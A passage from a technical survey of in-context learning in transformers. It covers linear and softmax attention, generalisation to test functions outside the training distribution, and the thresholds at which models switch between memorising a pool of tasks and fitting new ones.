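| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0 |
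| 500 | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 0.033 | 0.0005 | 0 |

Training on longer prompts lowers the limit but slightly raises the error on short prompts, because the layer shrinks its estimates less. With 10 examples, the second layer does worse than always predicting zero, while least squares recovers the function exactly. So even after converging to a global minimum, this layer is far less accurate than least squares, the algorithm that trained transformers were first thought to imitate.

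However, the formula gives a better guarantee for a single function than the norm bound does. It holds for every w, including vectors that would almost never appear in training, and the relative error is the same for all of them. The norm bound had to cover the case where a function lines up with the layer's errors, which can't happen here because the errors point in every direction equally often.

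This depends on the inputs varying equally in all directions. Suppose the variance is 1 in nine directions and 0.01 in the tenth. After training on prompts of 50 examples, the layer multiplies a function along one of the nine by 0.83, but a function along the tenth by only 0.05. Even with an unlimited test prompt, the error on the second function is about 90% of its variance. This error adds little to the training loss because functions along the tenth direction have small values.

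Zhang and colleagues' theorem also covers test functions that aren't linear. As both prompt lengths grow, the prediction approaches the best linear function through the origin. For f(x) = x³ with standard normal inputs, that function is 3x, and its mean squared error is 6, compared with 15 for predicting zero. For a constant function, which a softmax average predicts perfectly, the best linear function is zero.

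### New input scales

The layer's fixed divisor is suited only to inputs with the same covariance as those in training. Suppose the test inputs in the ten-dimensional example are twice as large, so that their covariance is 4I. The averaged products of inputs and labels are then four times as large for the same w, but the layer still multiplies them by 50/61. With a long prompt, its predictions are about 3.3 times too large, and its squared error is 5.2 times the function's variance, which is the error it would have if it predicted zero. Least squares would be unaffected by the change in covariance.

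A shift in the query alone does much less harm, because the model estimates w from the examples. In a long prompt, that estimate is nearly right whatever the query is.

Varying the input covariance during training is an obvious remedy, but it still leaves a large error, even though Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow again reaches a global minimum. If each direction's variance comes from an exponential distribution with mean 1, then with very long prompts A tends to one third of the identity. The layer then multiplies the component of w along a direction with variance λ by λ/3, so it recovers that component correctly only when λ = 3. The average squared error is a third of the average function variance, compared with three times that variance for A = I. Neither further training nor longer prompts will reduce the error below a third.

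The limitation comes from having one layer. According to *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), L layers of linear attention compute a polynomial of degree at most L in the prompt's input covariance. One layer scales a component with input variance s by a constant times s, which can equal 1 for only one value of s. Two layers could scale it by (5s − s²)/4, which equals 1 at both s = 1 and s = 4.

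Zhang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models in 20 dimensions. A model trained on inputs with identity covariance still worked on random covariances of average size 1, but failed when they were four or nine times as large. Training on random covariances helped, but this model still did worse than least squares at the largest scale. So depth and the softmax make the model more robust to new input scales, but it still doesn't fully implement least squares.

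The errors of all these models also jumped when the test prompt was longer than the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect the position encodings, the trained vectors that mark each place in the sequence, because training never updates the vectors for places beyond the end of the training prompts. The one-layer formula has no position encodings, so it avoids this problem.

### Training on low-dimensional families

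*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* studies training functions that, unlike those so far, don't vary in every direction. In its main setting, the inputs are standard normal, and each training function's weight vector comes from one of two r-dimensional subspaces at right angles, chosen with equal probability. The test weight vectors come from a third subspace, at an angle θ between the two, so training almost never produces them.

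The layer with the lowest training loss still predicts these functions well. If training prompts have n examples and test prompts at least as many, the expected squared error is below σ² + δ whenever

$$
n > \left(2(r + \sigma^2) + 1\right)\left(\frac{r}{\delta} - 1\right),
$$

where σ² is the noise variance. The condition contains neither the angle θ nor the full input dimension. With r = 5 and no noise, getting the error down to 5% of the average function variance takes 210 examples, whether the inputs have 10 dimensions or 1,000.

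As in the look-up setting, this follows because only the second moments of the training functions matter. A training distribution on two five-dimensional subspaces has the same second moments, up to scale, as a normal distribution on the ten-dimensional space they span. The optimal layer projects the prompt's estimate onto that space and multiplies it by n/(n + 11), which is again 50/61 for 50 examples. The training distribution has no mass between the two subspaces, but this does not affect the optimal layer.

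Outside the span the projection causes an error that no prompt can fix. If training uses only one r-dimensional subspace and the test subspace is tilted away from it by θ, then with unlimited prompts the error tends to

$$
r \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2 .
$$

At 30 degrees the layer loses a quarter of the function's variance, and at 90 degrees it loses all of it. A six-layer GPT-2 model in 20 dimensions had the same errors. Its prompts contained up to 150 examples, more than enough for least squares to recover any function exactly, so the errors come from what the model learned to ignore during training.

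GPT-2 behaved similarly on combinations of three cosine functions. After training on multiples of just one cosine, its error grew as the other two were added to the test function. After training only on multiples of each cosine separately, it predicted mixtures of all three with negligible error.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, extend the error formula to functions outside the combined span of several subspaces, where r becomes the dimension of that span. They also study how overlap between the subspaces affects training speed. Suppose two subspaces share a fraction κ of the dimensions of their combined span. For weights that start very small, the slow first part of training takes about

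$$
\frac{1 + \kappa}{1 + \sqrt{\kappa}}
$$

times as long as it does when the functions come from a single normal distribution on the whole span. The ratio is lowest at κ ≈ 0.17, where it saves about 17% of the time. The shared directions appear in every training function, so the layer learns them first. This raises v, which speeds up learning in the other directions. The derivation assumes a particular relation between the two growth rates, but simulations support the result. Overlap changes how soon the layer arrives at its solution, while the span decides which functions that solution can handle.

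### How many functions are enough

A training set with finitely many functions may not span the subspace they come from. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* calculates the consequences when the number of dimensions is large. Its training set has M₀ distinct functions from an r-dimensional subspace of D dimensions, each with many prompts. Let s be the smaller of r and M₀, which is the number of dimensions that the training functions span. With no noise, long training prompts and plenty of training data, the error formulas reduce to the following, as a share of the function's variance:

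- s/M for a function from the training set;
- 1 − s/r + s/M for a new function from the same subspace;
- 1 − s/D + s/M for a new function with no such structure.

The table shows the values for D = 100 and test prompts of M = 400 examples.

| Distinct functions | Subspace dimension | Training function | New, same subspace | New, unstructured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 | 0.025 | 0.525 | 0.925 |
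| 20 or more | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 100 or more | 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With 10 functions, the layer has learned half of the subspace, so it captures only half of a new function's variance on average. With 20 functions, the error is the same for new and familiar functions. Adding more functions from the same subspace changes nothing, because the first 20 already span it.

The second and third rows show the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy on structured functions. The specialised layer has a fifth of the general layer's error on these functions, because the projection removes sampling noise from 80 irrelevant directions. The projection also removes any signal in those directions, so the specialised layer is nearly useless on most other functions.

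These formulas come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations match them closely. In experiments with one softmax layer, the errors on training functions and on new functions from the subspace also fell with the subspace's dimension, but without a sharp transition.

The paper also describes a case in which training on infinitely long prompts makes the model worse. The estimate of w from each such prompt is exact and lies in the subspace. The loss then doesn't depend on how A acts on directions outside the subspace, so gradient descent leaves A's random starting values there. Test prompts are finite, so their estimates contain noise in those directions, and the random values pass it on to the prediction. When the training prompts are also finite, their estimates contain the same noise, and gradient descent adjusts A to suppress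 it. Two layers can therefore have equally low training losses but very different test errors on the same kind of function.

### Partial coverage

Real training sets are more likely to cover some directions weakly than to miss them altogether. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* derives the test error for any covariance C_train of the training functions and any covariance C_test of the test functions, again for many dimensions. One part of the error depends on C_test only through its total variance. The other is

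$$
e_{\text{misalign}} = \frac{1}{d}\operatorname{tr}\left(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal K\right),
$$

where the matrix 𝒦 depends on the training distribution, the prompt length and the amount of training data. It is large in directions where the training functions vary little.

The general expression for 𝒦 is complicated, but it simplifies when the training functions and prompts are unlimited. In a direction where the training functions have variance λ, the value of 𝒦 is

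$$
\left(\frac{s}{\lambda + s}\right)^2, \qquad s = \frac{\text{noise variance} + \text{average of } \lambda \text{ over directions}}{\text{examples per dimension}} .
$$

If there is no noise, the average λ is 1, and each prompt has two examples per dimension, then s = 0.5. A test function along a direction with λ = 2 loses 4% of its variance through misalignment. The loss rises to 69% at λ = 0.1 and 100% at λ = 0. The spanning condition is the limiting case of very long prompts, where s tends to zero and any positive λ is enough.

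Unlike the statistical bounds for deep networks, this formula still works when all test functions are multiples of one function. C_test then has rank one, and the error stays finite.

The measure also predicted errors outside the linear model. In a two-layer softmax transformer with 20-dimensional inputs, its rank correlation with test error across many test distributions was 0.99. A simpler measure, the trace of C_test times the inverse of C_train, reached 0.96. The experiment is strong evidence that coverage of the test directions matters in softmax models, but weaker evidence for the exact form of 𝒦.

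When there are few distinct training functions, the test distribution isn't always the best one to train on. If the test variances fall off as a power of the direction's rank, training functions with a somewhat steeper fall-off can give a lower test error, because a small training set can't cover all directions well and does better to cover the important ones. This advantage fades as the number of training functions grows. Extra training functions can increase the error when the test functions lie mostly in directions with little training variance.

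### When softmax attention becomes linear

All these results use linear attention, while practical models use softmax attention. The two are equivalent for normally distributed inputs and very long prompts.

Let a = Qx_query, so that the softmax weights an example x in proportion to exp(aᵀx). As *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* shows by completing the square, multiplying a normal density with mean zero and covariance Λ by this factor gives another normal density with the same covariance and a mean of Λa. In a long prompt, the weighted average of the inputs therefore approaches ΛQx_query. On a linear function, a softmax layer whose labels are multiplied by v predicts

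$$
\hat y_{\text{query}} \approx v\, \langle w,\ \Lambda Q\, x_{\text{query}}\rangle ,
$$

which is the linear-attention formula for long prompts. The prediction is correct for every w if vQ = Λ⁻¹.

*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* proves that the gradients converge as well, and uses this to extend Zhang and colleagues' theorem to softmax attention. For any ε, gradient flow on the softmax layer brings the loss within ε of its minimum if the prompts are long enough, though the theorem doesn't specify a length. In experiments with five-dimensional inputs, linear attention had a lower error than softmax attention at every prompt length, and the gap narrowed as the prompts grew.

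The required length can be large because the softmax relies on a small fraction of the examples. With identity covariance in ten dimensions, the limiting solution has v ≈ 1.78 and Q ≈ 0.56 times the identity. For a typical query, the softmax average is then about as noisy as a plain average over 1/24 of the examples.

This solution looks quite different from attention concentration, although both make the averaged input equal the query. Orthonormal features are linearly independent, so their weighted average can equal v_k only if all the attention is on v_k. Normally distributed examples lie on every side of a typical query, so their deviations from it can cancel. The weights move the weighted mean of the examples to the query without reducing their spread.

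For instance, take one-dimensional standard normal inputs, v = Q = 1 and the query 0.5. After weighting, the example inputs have mean 0.5 and variance 1. The prediction is right for every linear function through the origin, but for f(x) = x² it is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 instead of 0.25. A narrow window would work for both kinds of function, given enough examples. But if training uses only linear functions, narrowing the window would only add sampling noise, so it would not reduce the loss.

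The shape of the input distribution matters. On a unit sphere, any average of several different points lies inside the sphere, so the averaged input can't equal the query unless the window shrinks. Collins and colleagues found that the best window on the sphere therefore narrows as prompts get longer, even for linear functions. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) extends the long-prompt description to elliptical distributions, which are stretched versions of round ones. By symmetry, the averaged input still points along ΛQx_query, but unless the inputs are normally distributed, its length need not grow in proportion to the query. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) keeps the description in terms of local averages and describes a trained layer with several softmax heads as a sum of kernel regressors.

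Larger inputs also affect the two solutions differently. Doubling all the features helps a look-up layer, because every lead becomes four times as large and attention concentrates further. In the long-prompt limit, it makes the predictions of a softmax layer that estimates weights four times too large, as it does for linear attention. But in the ten-dimensional example, reaching that limit with doubled inputs would take more than 10²¹ examples. At realistic lengths, most of the attention falls on a few examples, and no prediction can exceed 1.78 times the largest label in absolute value.

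## Deep transformers trained on part of the space of linear functions

A deep transformer can memorise individual training functions, whereas a layer of linear attention can't, because its one matrix reflects only how the functions vary as a group. If the training functions come from a finite pool, a deep transformer can predict either by identifying which function in the pool produced the labels or by fitting a linear function to the examples. Identifying the function gives the lower training loss, but only fitting works for functions outside the pool.

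### Recognising a function and fitting one

Suppose the pool contains M equally likely linear functions with weight vectors w₁, …, w_M, and the labels have normally distributed noise with variance σ². The predictor with the lowest possible training loss averages the stored weight vectors according to how well each one fits the prompt:

$$
\hat w_{\text{pool}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j w_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - \langle w_j, x_i\rangle)^2\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - \langle w_l, x_i\rangle)^2\right)} .
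$$

This pool predictor is the Bayes predictor for the training distribution. If the weight vectors came from a standard normal distribution instead, the Bayes predictor would be ridge regression with the penalty σ²‖w‖².

The table compares the two for a pool that contains only the functions x and 3x. The noise variance is 0.25 and the query is 1.

| Target function | Examples | Correct answer | Pool predictor | Ridge regression |
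| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3x, in the pool | 1 → 3.5 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.80 |
| 5x, not in the pool | 1 → 5, 2 → 10 | 5 | 3.00 | 4.76 |

In the first row, noise has raised the label from 3 to 3.5. The pool predictor removes the noise completely because 3x is the only stored function near the label. In the second row, it chooses 3x again because that is the closest stored function. Further examples would only increase the probability it assigns to this wrong slope.

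The advantage on pool functions can last for many examples. In eight dimensions with the same noise, least squares still has an expected squared error of 0.33 after 15 examples, not counting the noise in the query's label. Ridge regression's error is somewhat lower. With a small pool, the pool predictor has almost no error by then.

### A threshold in the number of functions

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of the two predictors a transformer learns. The inputs had eight dimensions, each prompt held up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. For each pool size, they drew a fixed set of weight vectors from a standard normal distribution. They then trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model on about 128 million prompts, each with new inputs and noise.

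When trained on up to about 64 functions, the transformer matched the pool predictor and was close to optimal on the training functions but poor on new ones. As the pool grew further, the transformer's predictions approached those of ridge regression much faster than the pool predictor's did. At 2¹⁵ (32,768) functions, it predicted new functions about as well as ridge regression, even though another predictor would have had a lower training loss.

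A pool of that size is far from covering the space. In eight dimensions, the weight vector of a typical new function is about 0.95 away from the nearest one in the pool, so predicting with that nearest function would give a squared error of about 0.9. Halving the distance would take roughly 256 times as many functions.

Raventós and colleagues also tested functions halfway between two members of the pool. With 32 training functions, the transformer did no better on these than the pool predictor. With 1,024 it did better than the pool predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. The transformer wasn't simply remembering its training functions imprecisely, because it also outperformed a blurred pool predictor, which replaces each stored function with a cloud of similar ones, even when the clouds had the best width for new functions.

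The most informative test by Raventós and colleagues was to train on more prompts from the same pool of functions. When the pool held between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ functions, extra training moved the predictions away from those of ridge regression, including on new functions. Extra training moved the predictions closer once the pool size passed a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵. The threshold was the same whether they enlarged the batches or trained for more steps.

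The threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ when the dimension increased from 8 to 32. But the number of functions needed to cover the space to within a fixed distance grows exponentially with the dimension.

### When further convergence does harm

Below the threshold, a lower training loss can mean a higher error on unseen functions. The only part of the loss that training can remove is the Bayes gap, which here is the network's distance from the pool predictor. A proof that training brings a flexible network arbitrarily close to the minimum loss would therefore also prove that the network learns to recognise the pool. If the pool is small and the labels are noisy, such a network would predict other functions poorly.

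Raventós and colleagues followed this process in a smaller, four-layer transformer, whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² functions. With few functions, the distance from ridge regression fell at first, then rose as the model approached the pool predictor. The time taken to reach the minimum distance grew roughly as the square root of the pool size, so it about doubled when the number of functions quadrupled. Above 2¹⁰ functions this pattern broke down, and the distance was still falling after two million steps. Undertraining the models with large pools would not by itself produce such a sudden break.

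*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, published in November 2026, gives a reason why generalisation comes before memorisation. The paper studies kernel regression, which combines fixed features of the prompt and never learns new ones. It expands the pool predictor into polynomials in the entries of the prompt, and shows that kernel regression learns the low-degree terms first:

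- The degree-one term applies the mean of the training functions to the query.
- The main degree-three term is the estimate that linear attention makes, with the same shrinkage factor, N/(N + d + 1), for N examples in d dimensions.
- The terms that memorise have higher degrees. They depend on statistics of the pool beyond its mean and covariance, such as its skewness (how lopsided it is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are).

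A normal distribution has no such higher-order structure, so ridge regression lacks the memorising terms. For long prompts, it is therefore approximately the pool predictor cut off at degree three. On this account, a model that generalises has learned an incomplete version of the predictor that its training loss favours.

The paper also reports on networks trained with fixed random features. Their error on new functions fell after roughly 100,000 to a million prompts and rose again after about ten million. The rise happened as the networks learned the higher-degree terms.

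If the shape of the pool matters more than its size, a few well-chosen functions should be enough. In three dimensions, the paper trained a random-feature network on only four functions, with mean zero and identity covariance, whose weight vectors form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The network predicted new functions almost perfectly and had not memorised the four after a billion prompts, though it would in the limit of unlimited training. This resembles the six-function example for label-independent attention, but here nothing in the architecture stops the labels from affecting the weights.

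The paper then tested 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 functions, all with the same mean and covariance. The transformers first approached ridge regression on every pool. With an ordinary random pool, they then began to memorise. Memorisation began later with a symmetric pool whose excess kurtosis had been reduced to 0.3 times its original value, and with no excess kurtosis it did not begin during the run. Because every pool had the same number of functions, this is good evidence that higher-order statistics affect when memorisation begins in real transformers. It doesn't show that transformers learn the polynomial terms in the same way as kernel regression.

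### A race between mechanisms and a limit on storage

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the two procedures inside a two-layer transformer. They used Markov chains as tasks instead of linear functions. A Markov chain moves at random among a fixed set of states, here ten, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The transformer received sequences from a pool of chains and had to predict the next state.

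To generalise, the transformer again used look-up by matching. A circuit called an induction head found earlier occurrences of the current state in the prompt and read off which states followed them. To memorise, the transformer averaged information from the whole sequence into one vector that identified the chain. Its later feedforward block, a small neural network applied at each position, used that vector to retrieve the chain's stored probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues copied the vector from one sequence into another, the model predicted according to the first sequence's chain.

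Two thresholds separated the outcomes:

| Chains in the pool | Outcome of training |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than about 94 | The model memorises without learning the general two-state rule |
| Between about 94 and 7,000 | The model generalises, then memorises |
| More than about 7,000 | The model generalises and should stay that way |

The lower threshold arises because the induction head and memorisation compete during training. The induction head takes about the same time to form for any large enough pool, while memorising takes longer when there are more chains. Whichever circuit first predicts well receives most of the gradient, which slows the other's development. Gibson and colleagues tested this by slowing down the induction head, which roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the later feedforward block the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised the threshold tenfold.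 Close to the threshold, models that differed only in their random starting weights varied in whether they memorised or used the induction head.

The upper threshold appears to come from limited storage. The general solution lasted longer as the pool approached 7,000 chains, and its duration was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the pool size and 7,000. Because training time is finite, Gibson and colleagues extrapolated the threshold from this trend. A separate extrapolation from the share of chains the model memorised gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities lowered the limit by a factor of ten.

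A storage limit would also fit part of the regression results, but it can't explain all of them. Raventós and colleagues' larger transformer has about eight times as many weights in its layers as the smaller one, and its threshold is about eight times as high. But widening the larger transformer did not raise its threshold further. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions less accurate.

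### How much data it takes to specialise

A solvable model gives more precise estimates of when each strategy appears. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies documents whose words are drawn independently from one of M topics. Each topic gives a probability for each of the V words in the vocabulary. For a new topic, the best rule is to count each word's appearances so far, add one to every count and rescale the counts to sum to one. For the training topics, the best rule is to work out which of the M known topics produced the document.

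The counting rule belongs to a family with V² parameters, however many topics there are. Learning the topics themselves means estimating about MV probabilities. Cagnetta and Christensen accordingly derive the following scales for the total number of training words:

$$
\text{counting rule:}\ \frac{V^2}{2G}, \qquad \text{specialised rule:}\ MV,
$$

where G is the average improvement in prediction that the counting rule offers over treating all words as equally likely. With 32 words and 512 topics, the specialised rule becomes available at around 16,000 training words, or 128 documents of 128 words. Doubling the number of topics doubles this figure but leaves the first one unchanged, so the period in which the model generalises becomes longer.

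One-layer transformers followed both scales. Their loss on new topics fell, then rose steeply once the number of training words exceeded MV. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general strategy must eventually disappear as the training data grow, unless something limits the model or its training. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found is consistent with this, because a network with too little storage, or an optimiser that stops making progress toward the pool predictor, would be such a limit. A threshold measured with one network and training budget may therefore not hold for a larger network or a longer run.

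Training on very few prompts can cause a related problem even in linear attention. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, calculated the whole course of training for one layer with 10-dimensional inputs, 100 examples per prompt and a different function for each prompt. The error on new functions fell steadily with 100 training prompts, but with 10 it rose while the training loss fell almost to zero. The layer has 110 weights that affect its predictions, enough to fit ten answers individually. It memorises the prompts themselves, so drawing more prompts from the same functions would help. A transformer that memorises a pool of functions, by contrast, has already seen plenty of prompts from each one.

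The architecture also affects how well a model fits its pool. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) found in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* that, with enough training, attention on fixed nonlinear features can predict the functions of a small pool better than attention followed by a learned nonlinear output.

### Recovering the general solution

A network that has memorised its training functions may still contain much of the general procedure. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer transformers on a small pool of linear functions until their predictions for other functions got worse. They calculated the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. Directions in weight space that matter for many prompts should have much higher Fisher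 information than those that matter for only a few.

Keeping only the high-information directions in the second layer's feedforward block substantially improved predictions for new functions but worsened predictions for the pool. It closed about half the gap to the best error reached earlier in training. The same operation on that layer's attention weights only made predictions worse. This agrees with Gibson and colleagues' finding that the memorising circuit depends on the feedforward blocks.

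The simpler remedy is to stop training early, but one can't tell when to stop from the training loss. That requires measuring the error on functions outside the pool, not just on new prompts from functions in the pool.

### Leaving out part of the sphere

In all these experiments, the training functions were scattered over the whole space. Goddard and colleagues instead left out an entire region. They used ten-dimensional weight vectors of length one and drew the training functions from a cap, the set of vectors within an angle φ of a fixed direction v. The cap is half the sphere at φ = 90° and the whole sphere at 180°.

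The models were ten-layer GPT-2-style transformers trained on prompts of up to 50 examples, with one model for each cap angle from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each prompt used a newly drawn function from the cap, so there was no finite pool of functions to memorise. The models were tested on functions at increasing angles from v, almost as far as the opposite point −v.

Without label noise, models trained on caps with angles below about 120° predicted well inside the cap and worse outside it, although from 45° upward they had learned something useful about functions outside. Models trained on larger caps had low, nearly equal errors for all functions. With a noise variance of 0.25, the threshold was about 135°.

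Even the narrowest cap spans all ten dimensions, so the spanning condition for label-independent attention is not sufficient for these transformers. It may still be necessary, since Hill and colleagues found that transformers fail on weight vectors orthogonal to those in training.

A 120° cap covers most of a high-dimensional sphere, because most of the sphere lies near its equator. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains 94% of the sphere and a 135° cap contains 99.3%, so the 120° threshold is less impressive than it sounds. The models trained on half the sphere did not generalise to the other half. The models that succeed with a 120° cap are still extrapolating a long way, though, because the point −v is 60° from the edge of the cap.

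Early in training, the model trained on a 45° cap used only the component of each input along v. In effect, it applied the mean training function, up to a constant factor. This behaviour corresponds to the degree-one stage in the polynomial account of how models learn to generalise.

### Why the optimal predictor can't leave the cap

The Bayes predictor for a cap averages only functions in the cap, however many examples the prompt contains. Goddard and colleagues say the resulting weight vector always lies in the cap. More precisely, an average of vectors in the cap can lie inside the sphere, but it stays on the cap's side of the plane that cuts off the cap.

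For the target function −v, the closest possible average is cos(φ)v, so the Bayes predictor's squared error is at least (1 + cos φ)². The next table compares this bound with the error of the nearest single function in the cap.

| Cap angle φ | Share of the sphere in ten dimensions | Squared error of the nearest training function at −v | Lower bound for the Bayes predictor at −v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
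| 60° | 6% | 3 | 2.25 |
| 90° | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 120° | 94% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 0.59 | 0.09 |

With a long prompt, the Bayes predictor usually concentrates on a few functions at the edge of the cap, so its error should be closer to the third column than to the last. A model that predicts −v accurately therefore hasn't learned the Bayes predictor for its training distribution. Goddard and colleagues conclude that the transformers generalise because they fail to reach the optimum.

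This conclusion holds for noisy labels but needs a qualification for the experiments without noise. Ten noiseless examples in general position determine a linear function in ten dimensions exactly. From then on, least squares has no error on any function, so the training loss doesn't favor the Bayes predictor over it. For a function outside the cap, the Bayes formula isn't defined, because no function in the cap fits the labels. A model could therefore use its knowledge of the cap for the first nine examples and least squares after that. It would have the lowest possible training loss and still predict −v perfectly once it had ten examples. Models A and B in the earlier example with slopes between 1 and 2 differed in the same way.

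How much a model gains from specialising may also help explain the threshold. Knowing that the function lies in a 15° cap is very useful when examples are scarce, but a 120° cap rules out only 6% of the possibilities, so knowing that the function lies in it hardly lowers the training loss. Noise makes this knowledge useful for longer prompts too, which fits the later change at 135°. The explanation is incomplete, though, because in three dimensions the change still came at about 120°, even though a 120° cap contains only 75% of the sphere and there is more to gain from specialising.

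The angle also did not depend on depth in models with two, three and ten layers. But it is not universal. When the models had to predict only which of two classes an input belonged to, the change came at about 135°. In a small family of nonlinear functions, it came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how Goddard and colleagues drew the parameters. When they restricted the inputs to a cap and drew the functions from the whole sphere, they found a less regular change at about 105°.

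### Cap angle against number of functions

To combine the two kinds of task diversity, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, four for each pairing of 12 cap angles with ten pool sizes, which ranged from 4 to 2,048 functions. They counted a result as good if the error was below 1% of the largest possible error, which is a squared error below 0.04 for functions nearly opposite v.

| Training functions | Inside the cap | Far outside the cap |
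| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few for the size of the cap | Poor on new functions | Poor |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Good | Poor |
| Many, from a wide cap | Good | Good |

The boundaries between these regions run diagonally. The model must be trained on more functions to predict new ones well inside a wide cap than inside a narrow one, presumably because the same number of functions is spread more thinly across a wide cap.

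The diagram shows that the models need both a wide enough cap and more than a handful of training functions to predict well everywhere. The exact boundaries are less certain, because each model saw about 7.4 million prompts, compared with 128 million in Raventós and colleagues' main experiment. Goddard and colleagues report that their models had converged, but the other experiments suggest that a model trained on a finite pool can generalise for a long time before it memorises. Longer training might therefore shrink the region in which the models predict well everywhere.

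### What specialisation buys

Models trained on narrow caps are less accurate outside the cap, but they need fewer examples for functions inside it. In a 15° cap, guessing the central function v before seeing any examples gives an average squared error of about 0.06. Given five noiseless examples, least squares would typically return the shortest weight vector that fits them, which has an average squared error of 0.5 because five examples leave half of the ten directions undetermined.

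Models trained on caps of up to about 90° showed this advantage, outperforming least squares on short prompts with functions from their own cap. Models trained on caps above 120° performed about as well as least squares, except that their error did not fall to exactly zero after ten examples. The advantage also disappeared as prompts grew longer. With many examples, the model trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares even on functions from that cap.

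## Functions of a kind absent from training

A transformer can predict every linear function accurately without having been trained on any other kind. If the labels in a prompt follow a parabola or a wave, no linear function fits them. The model might select the closest fit from a class of functions it learned in training, or it might work out the unfamiliar function from the examples, which would be learning in a stronger sense. These possibilities are easiest to tell apart in small transformers, because the experimenter knows exactly which functions they were trained on.

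### Choosing between trained classes

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on mixtures of function classes. In one run, half of the roughly one billion prompts came from dense linear functions, with 20 nonzero coefficients, and half from sparse ones, with two. After 16 examples, which is too few to determine 20 coefficients, the model did about as well on each class as a model trained on that class alone, so having to infer the class from the prompt added almost no error.

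Models trained on only one of the two classes did poorly on the other, although both classes are linear. On functions with about four nonzero coefficients, the mixture model's predictions lay between those of the two specialised models. These functions were unusual in training but not excluded from it, because dense training gives positive density to every linear function. The result may be a first sign that the model combines classes, but it doesn't show that the model can predict functions of a kind absent from training.

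Yadlowsky and colleagues therefore trained a model on two classes of function that have little in common, lines and cosine waves of one variable, then tested it on weighted sums of the two. The model predicted pure lines and pure waves well. It also gave reasonable predictions when one part of the sum dominated, but its predictions were erratic when both parts contributed substantially.

A small example shows why selection fails here. Suppose a predictor can fit either a line f(x) = ax or a wave f(x) = b cos(2πx), and the target is x + cos(2πx). The examples are 0 → 1, 0.5 → −0.5 and 1 → 2, and the query is 1.5, where the correct answer is 0.5.

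| Function fitted | Total squared error on the examples | Prediction | Squared error at the query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 2.80 | 2.10 | 2.56 |
| Wave | 1.17 | −1.17 | 2.78 |
| Line plus wave | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Selection yields the wave because it fits the examples better, but the wave's prediction for the query is badly wrong. More examples would strengthen the preference for the wave, although it would still be the wrong function. Three examples are more than enough to determine the sum's two coefficients, provided the predictor's candidates include sums of the two classes.

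The same study also tested extreme members of a trained class. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and at most about 100 of the billion prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Predictions stayed good as frequencies became less common, but became poor at frequencies that almost never appeared in training.

### One trained combination

Zhang, Wang and colleagues replicated and extended these results in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025). They trained two GPT-2 models on multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. One also received multiples of sin 3x, while the other received weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x instead, with the same total amount of training. The table gives the models' mean squared errors after 31 to 40 examples.

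| Test functions | Trained without sums | Trained with one kind of sum | Random guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single waves, on average | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.042 |
| sin x and cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.093 |
| cos x and cos 2x | 0.0078 | 0.0009 | 0.091 |
| cos x and sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.0053 | 0.101 |
| All four waves | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

Neither model was trained on any of the sums listed. On the sum of all four waves, the model trained on one other sum had an error about 260 times lower. It had evidently learned to add waves, not just to fit the one sum in its training. The exception is the sum of sin x and cos x, where both models did well. Such a sum is a single wave of the same frequency shifted sideways, so it may not have required any adding.

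Products were harder. Training on four other products lowered the error on sin x times cos 2x from 0.023 to 0.0022, but lowered the error on the product of all four waves only from 0.051 to 0.007. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found compositions, which feed the output of one function into another, harder still. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-3, an extensively pretrained language model, on function fitting, and it too failed on compositions unless its fine-tuning data included a few of them.

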